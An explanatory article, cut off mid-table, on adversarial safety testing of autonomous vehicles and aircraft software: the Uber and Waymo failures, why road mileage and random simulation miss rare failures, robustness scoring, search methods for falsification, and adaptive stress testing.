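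The safety property for a search is that the car must not touch the pedestrian. The search would have needed two disturbances, a person crossing away from a crosswalk and a classification that changes from moment to moment. Many testers would include only the first. If a simulator always supplies the correct label, the software keeps the pedestrian's past positions and might predict her path correctly. With four possible classes and a change allowed every half second, five seconds of driving gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences of labels. A search algorithm would be useful there, although random sampling might also have found a bad sequence, because so many of them erase the pedestrian's past positions.

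After the crash, Volvo ran a much smaller exercise of this kind. It simulated its standard emergency braking 20 times, varying the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors.

Uber already knew that people crossed mid-block. Its operators routinely encountered them, and it trained operators for such crossings with motorised dummies on a closed course. The changing labels were less obvious from outside, but an engineer who knew that each change erased the object's history had good reason to test the effect.

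### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained why in a recall filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

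The cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. It had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting at a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. Waymo's filing does not describe the tests that this release had passed. Presumably they either left out such encounters or did not produce the prediction that set the car moving.

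Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Police or school authorities issued 12 citations between then and mid-November, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. All 3,067 vehicles that ran the software had the defect. They received the update between 5 and 17 November 2025, and Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It reported no collisions.

Waymo believed that its updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), but the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after the repair. Some may have involved cars still waiting for the update. The district had counted 19 incidents in all, and in one of them a student was still in the road, according to The Robot Report.

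The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident on 12 January 2026, well after the update. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car had stopped correctly, so the same violation seems to have had a different cause this time, and Waymo's correction to the priority feature could not have prevented it.

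On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

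Both statements could be true, and neither shows how well the fix worked. Cars drove with the defect for about two months before the fix, and there have been roughly nine months of school since. Even if the fix had cut the monthly rate by three-quarters, the later period would have produced slightly more incidents than the earlier one. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot work out the rate. A car can also pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation. The regulator's count does show that the violations continued after Waymo considered the defect repaired.

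In late November Waymo issued two more recalls on the same day, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026) explains in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that one was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and the other for cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. In one case a car drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were holding back traffic. California barred the company from its freeways, and Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide. Waymo had fixed one of the two defects before filing and was still working on the other.

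In a letter about an earlier recall in 2026, NHTSA described Waymo software that could drive a car into a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed an update, but by October its cars were driving in closed lanes again.

A search could probably have found the original school bus failure if it had tested the safety property that a car stopped for a school bus stays stopped until the bus turns off its signals. The disturbances would be small movements by the bus and nearby traffic, such as another bus pulling up behind, which might make the software calculate that the car was in the way. A search for collisions might have found nothing, since the cars could still detect and avoid people as they drove past. Waymo knew the law and its cars' rule for clearing the way, so it had reason to test the two together whenever it changed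 the predictions.

To find the January failure before deployment, a tester would have had to treat the remote assistant as part of the environment and a wrong answer as a disturbance. That is easier to think of afterwards, although people do make such mistakes. For the freeway closures, the property to test would be that the car never enters a closed lane, and the disturbances would be different arrangements of cones, signs and police vehicles. A simulator might well have lacked a moving police roadblock. Waymo had more reason to test ordinary construction zones, because it already knew after the earlier recall that its cars could drive into them.

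## Why road miles and random simulation miss rare failures

Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before one of them killed a pedestrian there. A long record without a serious failure is the most natural evidence that a system is safe, and a developer can collect it without designing a search for failures. The strength of this evidence depends on how rare the failures are.

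### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose that each mile ends in a failure with probability *p*, whatever happened on the other miles. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* has to drive so far that a car with a rate of *p* would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

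The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. The unit can also be a trip, a flight hour or a simulator run. For example, Uber's 50,000 trips without hitting a pedestrian ruled out only rates above about one in 17,000 trips.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), applied this calculation to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A developer would need to drive automated cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

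This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Safe cars would also usually fail the test: a car exactly as safe as the average driver has a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a car twice as safe has only about a 22% chance.

Measuring the rate, or showing an improvement on human drivers, takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated the mileage needed for three kinds of event at 95% confidence.

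| Miles needed to... | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| match the human rate, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| show that the rate is 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 8.8 billion miles comes from the need to observe about 96 deaths. Driving 11 billion miles gives the developer an 80% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement, compared with only 50% for 5 billion miles. The required mileage grows roughly with the inverse square of the improvement. Detecting a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles, which the fleet of 100 cars would need almost 10,000 years to drive.

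Human driving also changes in the meantime. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, then rose again to about 1.35, according to a more recent figure from Koopman and Widen. A developer who spent decades collecting the miles would be comparing its cars with an outdated human death rate.

### A billion hours of flight

Aviation sets much stricter targets. The most frequently quoted requirement for airliners, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But by the 3/*p* rule, demonstrating that rate takes three billion failure-free hours, which 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about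 340 years to accumulate.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that should fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, the system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. That is 1.14 million years for one copy, or 114 years for 10,000 copies running at once.

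Littlewood and Strigini calculated how long software can be expected to keep running without failure after a clean test record. If an observer starts with no opinion about the software and it then runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only about a 9% chance of another 10,000. An observer can be more optimistic only with other grounds for confidence, such as experience with similar systems. Anyone who expects a million clean hours after a 1,000-hour test must in effect have expected them before the test.

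These calculations assume the software stays the same, but engineers repair the faults they find, so the software should improve during the test. Butler and Finelli examined an experiment in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Engineers would also need another long run to show that a repair had not added a new fault.

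Redundancy does not remove the problem, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so even independently written programs can fail together. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that the two could actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often, and that a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal it.

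Littlewood and Strigini quote certification guidance for aircraft software that sets no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could estimate them with enough confidence. The guidance calls for good engineering practice instead. British nuclear guidance ruled out assuming that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, which leaves other safeguards to provide the rest of the protection.

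### Counting failures in a simulator

Simulation is faster and safer than road testing, but in random testing failures still turn up only as often as chance produces them. If *n* runs produce *m* failures, the tester estimates the failure probability as *m*/*n*. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives the relative error of this estimate, meaning its standard deviation divided by the true value, as

√((1 − *p*)/(*np*)).

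For a rare failure, 1 − *p* is almost 1, so a relative error of δ requires about 1/(*p*δ²) runs. If *p* is 1 in 100,000 and the tester wants a 10% error, that is 100,000 × 100, or 10 million runs. They would contain about 100 failures, give or take 10. With only 100,000 runs, the tester would expect one failure, and the relative error would be 100%. The tester would also have about a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

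Ten million runs may be feasible. If each run simulates a minute of driving in real time, they take about 19 years on one processor but only a week on 1,000. For a failure probability of one in a billion, however, the same accuracy takes 100 billion runs, or about 190 years on 1,000 processors.

Random testing is least likely to reach the failures that matter most. Uesato and colleagues found that random tests missed failures that a search exposed. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) uses importance sampling, which tests hard scenarios more often and then adjusts the probability estimate to account for the extra hard cases.

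### The curse of rarity

The same scarcity affects how the software learns. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) defines the curse as dangerous events being so rare, among so many possible situations, that most driving data contain very little information about them.

Engineers train a neural network on batches of examples, adjusting its parameters after each batch in the direction that would have improved its average result. If one example in a million is dangerous, most batches contain none. The ordinary examples provide little information about danger, but each still shifts the parameters slightly, and this noise can obscure the useful signal from the dangerous ones.

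Liu and Feng quantify the noise by comparing two ways of estimating the right direction from the same batch of data. One uses every example, and the other sets the contribution of the ordinary examples to zero. Both are right on average, but if dangerous examples make up a fraction 10⁻ʳ of the data, the variance of the first is at least 10ʳ times larger. With one dangerous example in a million, it is at least a million times larger.

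This result assumes that the pushes from ordinary examples cancel out on average and are typically as large as those from dangerous ones. Liu and Feng expect the second assumption to hold mainly at the start of training, when the parameters are still close to random, so the factor of a million may not apply later in training.

Existing methods for training on unbalanced data usually handle ratios below 1,000 to 1, according to Liu and Feng, but the ratios in safety-critical driving often exceed a million to 1. The imbalance is worse for failures that involve a sequence of errors. Misclassifying an object in one camera frame will probably do no harm, but several such errors in a row can be dangerous, as they were in Tempe, and a particular sequence is far rarer than any single error in it. Examples also become scarcer as cars get safer. If engineers halve the rate of dangerous events, they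 need twice as much driving to collect the next one.

There are ways to reduce the shortage of useful examples. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) argue that near misses count as useful examples, because the software also needs to learn from avoided crashes. In the later version, they note that people learn to drive in under 100 hours without having seen most of the dangers, so software that reasons better might need fewer examples. Neither point helps a tester measure how often the finished system fails. Rarity is a problem even for adversarial testing when the search algorithm learns by trial and error. If it receives a reward only for a crash, it may run for a very long time with nothing to learn from.

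### Whether the fleets have now driven enough

Defenders of road testing can reasonably say mileage that looked impossible in 2016 is now routine. When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's self-driving cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 50 million of them since the end of March. It now drives more miles in six weeks than the imaginary fleet of 100 cars would in a year.

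Waymo compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The rates include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

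Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, and Waymo had about three. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 161 million miles to show a 20% reduction in injuries. Waymo has driven well over that distance, and its reduction is far larger than 20%.

Waymo produced this comparison itself, although it uses crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator and publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, did a separate study. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the IIHS study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Hughes (2026), in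 *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is sceptical of the study, noting that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human crashes.

The comparison with human drivers needs several adjustments. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day, and it excludes freeways. The human figures include drunk drivers and old cars. In an insurance study that Waymo describes, covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all cars and 90% fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The small difference partly answers Koopman and Widen's objection about newer equipment.

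Even with these reservations, the fleet's record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have caused or suffered fewer injuries per mile than human drivers in the same places. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew there, but that the rate per mile fell.

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Its total is close to the 275-million-mile threshold, but that threshold applies only to a record with no deaths. Kalra and Paddock's largest figures apply to cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers. Showing a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles, which Waymo would need more than 50 years to drive at its current pace. But if its cars actually cut deaths by 80%, about 580 million miles would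 give it a good chance of showing that they beat the national rate, and it could reach that total around the end of 2027.

### What a good average leaves unknown

A low average crash rate can hide a particular defect. Suppose a defect injures somebody once in 50 million miles. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, it would account for about five of roughly 180 injury crashes, and removing it would lower the injury rate by only about 3%. The crash totals would not show that the five had a common cause. A defect that appears once in a billion miles would probably not have appeared yet. Crash tables also omit some violations, such as illegally passing school buses, which led to Waymo's 2025 recall.

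The average also doesn't automatically carry over to a new city. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers have no established way to convert a figure from one environment to another. The miles driven in the new city may be too few to prove much. In Atlanta, one of its newer cities, Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries, which it lists as a 100% reduction. But its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there, and human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had no such crashes about 15% of the time.

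Austin gives a further reason for caution. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents the city as an exception to the favourable IIHS result, but Waymo's data show 84% fewer injury crashes there. Both could be correct, because the two analyses cover different mileage and may not count the same crashes. Analysts also pointed out in a report by Quartz (2026) that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads it has mapped in advance. None of its five areas has much snow, so its record provides almost no evidence of how safely its cars would drive in a snowy city.

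A new version of the software raises the same problem, even on roads where the cars already drive. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because dividing them by release would leave too few for a reliable comparison. At Waymo's rate of about four million miles a week, a release used for a month would cover roughly 17 million miles. If a given failure never occurred in those miles, the 3/*p* rule would exclude only rates above about one in six million miles, and the public would already have been exposed to the release for a month.

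A run of successful releases is some evidence that the next one will be good. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a development method. After *n* successes in *n* attempts, this observer should put the chance that the next attempt succeeds at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 good releases, the chance that the next one is bad is still about 1 in 22. Waymo says that it evaluates every new version against its safety criteria before release. Earlier versions drove the fleet's miles, so the assurance for a new version has to come mainly from those evaluations.

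## What an adversarial test searches for

A developer testing a new software version can ask three questions about failure, and Corso and colleagues define a task for each. As before, *x* is a sequence of disturbances, *f*(*x*) is the run it produces, ψ is the safety property and *p*(*x*) is the probability of the sequence.

| Task | What the tester looks for | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
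| Falsification | any *x* such that *f*(*x*) ∉ ψ | whether the system can fail, and one way it happens |
| Most-likely failure | arg max *p*(*x*) such that *f*(*x*) ∉ ψ | which single failure is most probable in use |
| Failure probability | *P*(failure) = E[1{*f*(*x*) ∉ ψ}] | how often the system will fail in use |

In the second formula, arg max gives the most probable sequence that ends in failure. In the third, the expression 1{…} equals 1 when the run fails and 0 when it doesn't, so its average over sequences drawn from *p* is the chance of failure.

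Suppose a car's planner hits the pedestrian at the crosswalk in 51 of the possible sequences. In one of them she turns back halfway, which has a probability of one in a million. Each of the other 50 involves an odd combination of sensor errors and has a probability of one in 10 million. Falsification could return any of the 51, and will probably return one of the odd ones if all are equally easy to find. The most likely failure is the pedestrian turning back. The total failure probability is six in a million, so fixing the most likely failure would remove only a sixth of the risk.

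Engineers who are still changing the design can use any failure, because each one is something to investigate. Knowing the most likely failure helps them decide what to fix first. A regulator deciding whether to accept the system will mainly want the failure probability. When disturbances vary continuously, as wind speed does, *p*(*x*) is a probability density, which can be used to rank scenarios but does not give the probability of any one of them.

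### Scoring the runs that end safely

If a tester records only whether each run passed, a car that stops 10 centimetres from a pedestrian gets the same result as one that stops 10 metres away. The search needs a score that falls as a run gets closer to failure, and it looks for the sequence with the lowest score. For collisions, the simplest score is the miss distance, the smallest gap between two vehicles during the run. Robustness is a more general score, because a computer can calculate it from any safety property written in temporal logic.

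*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes tests of a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The robustness of a run is 120 minus the car's highest speed in that time. The tester sets the throttle at seven evenly spaced moments over 50 seconds, and the simulator fills in the values between them. Full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds and a robustness of +0.42. Full throttle at all seven gives −0.21, which is a failure. A pass-or-fail record would not distinguish the +0.42 run from one in which the car never moved, which would have a robustness of 120. Random sampling never broke the speed limit in ten attempts of up to 1,500 runs each.

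For properties with several conditions, the computer scores each condition and combines the results. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) sets out the usual rules. A condition such as *d* < 500 scores 500 − *d*, which is positive when the condition is true. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "always" takes the smallest score over the whole run.

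The rule against near mid-air collisions is □¬(*d*ₕ < 500 ∧ *d*ᵥ < 100), where *d*ₕ and *d*ᵥ are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet. The part in brackets scores min(500 − *d*ₕ, 100 − *d*ᵥ). "Not" turns this into max(*d*ₕ − 500, *d*ᵥ − 100), and "always" takes the minimum over time:

ρ = minₜ max(*d*ₕ(*t*) − 500, *d*ᵥ(*t*) − 100).

The formula takes the larger of the two margins because enough distance in either direction keeps the aircraft apart. It takes the minimum over time because one bad moment is enough for a failure. Here is a run with three time steps:

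| Step | *d*ₕ | *d*ᵥ | *d*ₕ − 500 | *d*ᵥ − 100 | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 300 | 1,500 | 200 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 700 | 80 | 200 | −20 | 200 |
| 3 | 450 | 130 | −50 | 30 | 30 |

The smallest value in the last column is 30, so the run scores 30. If the last vertical distance were 90 feet, the margins at step 3 would be −50 and −10. The larger of these is −10, so the run would score −10 and count as a failure.

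The score of 30 comes entirely from the vertical distance at step 3. Moving the aircraft closer together horizontally at that moment would not change the score, and neither would a small change at the other two steps. A search that uses only the final score has to find out by trial and error which changes matter.

Some tests have no useful measure of how close a run came to failure. For these, Uesato and colleagues used earlier versions of the system under test, which fail more often. They trained a neural network on those failures to predict which starting conditions are dangerous, then ran the final version from the conditions with the highest predicted risk. One of their test systems, a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, typically fell about once in 110,000 random runs. With the predictions, they typically needed 33 runs to make it fall. The method would not work if the final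 version failed in completely different ways from its predecessors.

### How differences of scale mislead the search

The aircraft rule measures both distances in feet, but the two are not equally easy to change. Consider two runs that both end safely:

- In run A, the aircraft pass at the same altitude, 1,500 feet apart horizontally. The robustness is 1,000.
- In run B, one aircraft passes directly over the other, 600 feet higher. The robustness is 500.

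By this measure run B is closer to failure, so the search would concentrate on scenarios like it. But an aircraft flying at 400 feet per second, or about 240 knots, covers 1,000 feet in two and a half seconds, so a small difference in timing could have turned run A into a near mid-air collision. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, the rate in a typical first climb advisory, needs 20 seconds to cover the 500 feet in run B.

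Dividing each distance by its limit reverses the order of the two runs. With *d*ₕ/500 − 1 and *d*ᵥ/100 − 1 as the margins, run A scores 2 and run B scores 5. The sign of every score stays the same, so the same runs count as failures. A badly scaled score therefore does not produce false alarms, but it can make the search spend all its runs in the wrong place and find no failures, which the developer may mistake for a sign that the system is safe.

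A quantity with large values can also mask the effect of a smaller one on the score. Zhang and colleagues describe a rule that a car must be going faster than 20 whenever its engine exceeds 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). At each moment the score is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 2,000 rpm, the score is 2,000 whether the car is crawling or driving fast, so it gives the search no information about the effect of the car's speed. The score depends on the choice of units. If the tester measures engine speed in revolutions per hour, the same moment scores 120,000.

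Rescaling helps only if the tester picks a sensible range for each quantity, and Corso and colleagues point out that the range may be unknown in advance. In an example from *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023), using a single scale for speed and engine revolutions turns a raw score of 45 into 45/2,100, or about 0.02, so the run appears close to failure even though its speed is far from the limit. According to *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022), one requirement can hide another even after appropriate scaling.

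Zhang and colleagues avoid combining the scores. Their search works on one part of the property at a time, choosing the part whose score it has recently lowered most, relative to that part's scale. In their experiments, changing the units had almost no effect on the search's success.

### Why a collision alone says little

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane too late for any planner to avoid a crash. A search that controls the other car can produce such a collision against almost any system, good or bad, so the developer learns very little from finding one.

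Robustness does not solve this problem, because it measures how badly a run violated the property, not how likely the run was. Under the aircraft rule, the lowest possible score is −100, when the two aircraft are in exactly the same place. A search for the lowest score would keep working towards that direct hit even if a failure scoring −10 were a thousand times more likely. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues developed, treats all failures as equally bad, and once it has found one, it searches for more probable ones.

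A tester can build probability into the score in more than one way. Corso and colleagues describe a rule that gives a safe run its ordinary score and a failed run the negative of its probability, −*p*(*x*). The search looks for the lowest score, so any failure ranks ahead of any safe run, and the most probable failure ranks first. But the score jumps at the boundary between safe runs and failures, which can make the search harder. The tester can instead subtract a multiple of the probability from every run's score, giving *c*(*x*) − λ*p*(*x*), where *c*(*x*) is the ordinary score and λ is a weight that the tester chooses. If λ is too large, a common near miss may score lower than a rare failure. For example, a safe run with a score of 30 and a weighted probability of 50 would get −20, while a failure with a score of −10 and a weighted probability of 1 would get −11.

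If disturbances at different moments are independent, the probability of a sequence is the product of their probabilities. Six events that each have a one-in-ten chance are together as unlikely as one one-in-a-million event. A search for the most likely failure can therefore compare one extreme swerve with a series of small misfortunes, and engineers may learn more about the software from the series. The ranking of failures depends on how accurate the model of the environment is. If the model understates how often drivers drift across the centre line, the search will rank head-on collisions too low.

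Plain falsification is more informative when the tester limits the disturbances to reasonable ones. Some researchers, for instance, penalise scenarios in which other drivers break traffic laws. A collision in which everybody else drove legally is much stronger evidence against the planner than one caused by another driver's last-second swerve, but the tester still has to check whether the car could have avoided it.

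### How the search chooses its next scenario

Optimisation methods run a complete sequence of disturbances, score it and use the score to change the sequence. A search that accepted only improvements could get stuck on a near miss that no small change turns into a failure. Simulated annealing avoids this by sometimes accepting a worse sequence, with probability exp(−β × the increase in score). If β is 0.1, the search accepts a sequence that scores 10 feet worse about 37% of the time, but one that scores 50 feet worse less than 1% of the time. Other methods combine parts of several promising sequences, or fit a statistical model to past scores and use it to choose the next run.

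An optimiser needs only a score from the simulator, so it suits developers who want to keep the rest private. But it usually doesn't use information about what happens during the run, and it works poorly on long runs because they have so many possible sequences.

Path planning builds the sequence step by step. Corso and colleagues explain the most common method, the rapidly exploring random tree, which starts with the opening situation as its only state:

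1. Pick a random state, such as a certain position and speed for each vehicle.
2. Find the state already in the tree that is nearest to it.
3. Choose a disturbance that should move the simulation from there towards the random state.
4. Simulate one step and add the result to the tree as a new branch.

The tree spreads into situations the search has not yet visited, and many scenarios can share the same beginning. One variant starts from a collision and works backwards, which helped to find rare failures of an adaptive cruise control system. These methods need a simulator that can return to an earlier state or replay a run exactly, which is difficult if the simulation contains randomness that the tester doesn't control. They also need to measure the distance between states to find the nearest one, and Lee and colleagues note that it is unclear how to do this when each state combines many quantities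 of different types and scales.

With reinforcement learning, the search produces a policy for reacting to the system under test. A simulated pedestrian might learn to wait while the car slows down and step out when it speeds up. The policy chooses one disturbance at a time, so the method can handle long runs. It also works well when the simulator is random. But it may need a very large number of runs, and the training can be difficult to get right.

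In the latest approach, a language model proposes the scenarios. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 mini the safety property, the names of the inputs, the results of recent runs and the moment when each run came closest to failure. They tested the model on 21 properties from a 2025 competition for falsification tools. It matched or beat the best competitor on 14, and on six it found a failure with its first simulation in all ten attempts. Names such as "throttle" and "speed" let a language model make a sensible first guess, whereas a purely numerical search starts with no information.

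The language model also failed on some properties where simpler methods worked. On four properties it found nothing within its limit of 100 runs. On another, with a neural network controller, it found a failure in only one of ten attempts, while random sampling found one in all ten and needed about 39 runs on average. The best competing tool, FReaK, which fits a simplified model of the system to the runs so far, had the top competition result on 20 of the 21 properties and found a failure in every attempt on those 20. A developer would be wise to try more than one kind of search before concluding that a system has no failures.

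Most of these methods stop after finding one failure, or the single most likely one. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that falsification usually covers only a limited part of the failures that exist. To find more varied failures, researchers have begun to use diffusion models, which are neural networks that learn to turn random noise into realistic examples. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses one to generate many different sequences of sensor errors that make a car crash. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) uses diffusion to search over the surroundings and the run together. If one traffic situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and one run in 1,000 fails in that situation, a search that handles them separately has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a failure on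 each try.

### How other kinds of test differ

Random testing finds rare failures slowly, but its results are easy to interpret. If 40 of 100 random runs fail, the failure probability is about 40%. An adversarial test could produce the same 40 failures even if the real probability were one in a billion, because the search selects difficult runs. The tester has to reweight the results before using them to estimate how often failures occur.

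An engineer who writes an edge case by hand has to imagine the exact sequence of events. In an adversarial test, the search algorithm chooses the combinations and timing of disturbances, so the engineer only has to imagine the kinds of disturbance, such as camera errors.

Formal proof is used to rule out failures and falsification to find one, but either can end without an answer. Lee and colleagues point out that when an automated prover fails to find a proof, the property may still be true. When their own search found no near mid-air collision, they also could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. More computing power will not always resolve this, because for many practical systems no general procedure can decide whether the property holds.

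"Adversarial" also describes attacks on image classifiers, in which someone changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the software give the wrong label. The changes have to be small so that the correct label stays the same. After a larger change, a person would have to look at the picture and decide what it now shows. In a driving simulator, the positions of the car and the pedestrian determine whether they collided, so a tester can change the scene as much as necessary, as long as it stays plausible. Uesato and colleagues, for example, limited their search to situations from the range on which the system had trained.

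Uesato and colleagues use "adversary" for an algorithm that searches for failures. The disturbances it chooses may represent events in which nobody intends harm, such as a gust of wind, a faulty sensor or a pedestrian who changes her mind. A real attacker would call for a different test, because somebody who can interfere with a sensor on purpose can cause a sequence of errors that would almost never happen by chance. A tester worried about sabotage therefore shouldn't dismiss a failure because *p*(*x*) is tiny.

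## Adaptive stress testing and what it found in aircraft software

In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learning agent chooses the disturbances one step at a time and learns to maximize its total reward. Lee and colleagues were helping the FAA validate ACAS X, so they could try the method on prototypes of software that airliners were going to carry.

### How the rewards rank the runs

The agent gets one of three rewards at each step:

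- If the run has just ended in a failure, it earns a fixed amount, *R*ₑ.
- If the run has just ended safely, it loses the miss distance *d*.
- At every earlier step, it collects log *p*(*x* | *s*), the natural logarithm of the probability of disturbance *x* in the current state *s*.

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so unlikely disturbances lower the agent's score. A disturbance with a one-in-ten chance lowers it by 2.3 points, and one with a one-in-a-million chance lowers it by 13.8. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the logarithms for a run add up to the logarithm of the probability of its whole sequence. Since every failure gets the same *R*ₑ, the failure with the highest total is the most probable one.

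A failure also has to outrank the runs that end safely, which are usually far more probable. If a failure has probability *p*₁ and a safe run has probability *p*₂, their totals are *R*ₑ + ln *p*₁ and −*d* + ln *p*₂. The failure ranks higher only if

*R*ₑ + *d* > ln(*p*₂/*p*₁).

If the safe run is a million times more probable, the left side must exceed 13.8. If *R*ₑ is too small for that, the search can return an ordinary near miss as its best result even though a failure exists.

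Suppose two aircraft approach each other over three steps. At each step, one pilot flies steadily (probability 0.9), drifts gently towards the other aircraft (0.099) or dives at it (0.001). Two sequences end in a near mid-air collision: drifting twice and then flying steadily, and flying steadily twice and then diving. If the pilot flies steadily throughout, the aircraft pass safely, 300 feet apart. The tester measures the distance *d* in hundreds of feet, so here *d* = 3.

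| Run | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Total if *R*ₑ = 0 | Total if *R*ₑ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, drift, steady (failure) | 0.0088 | −4.73 | −4.73 | 5.27 |
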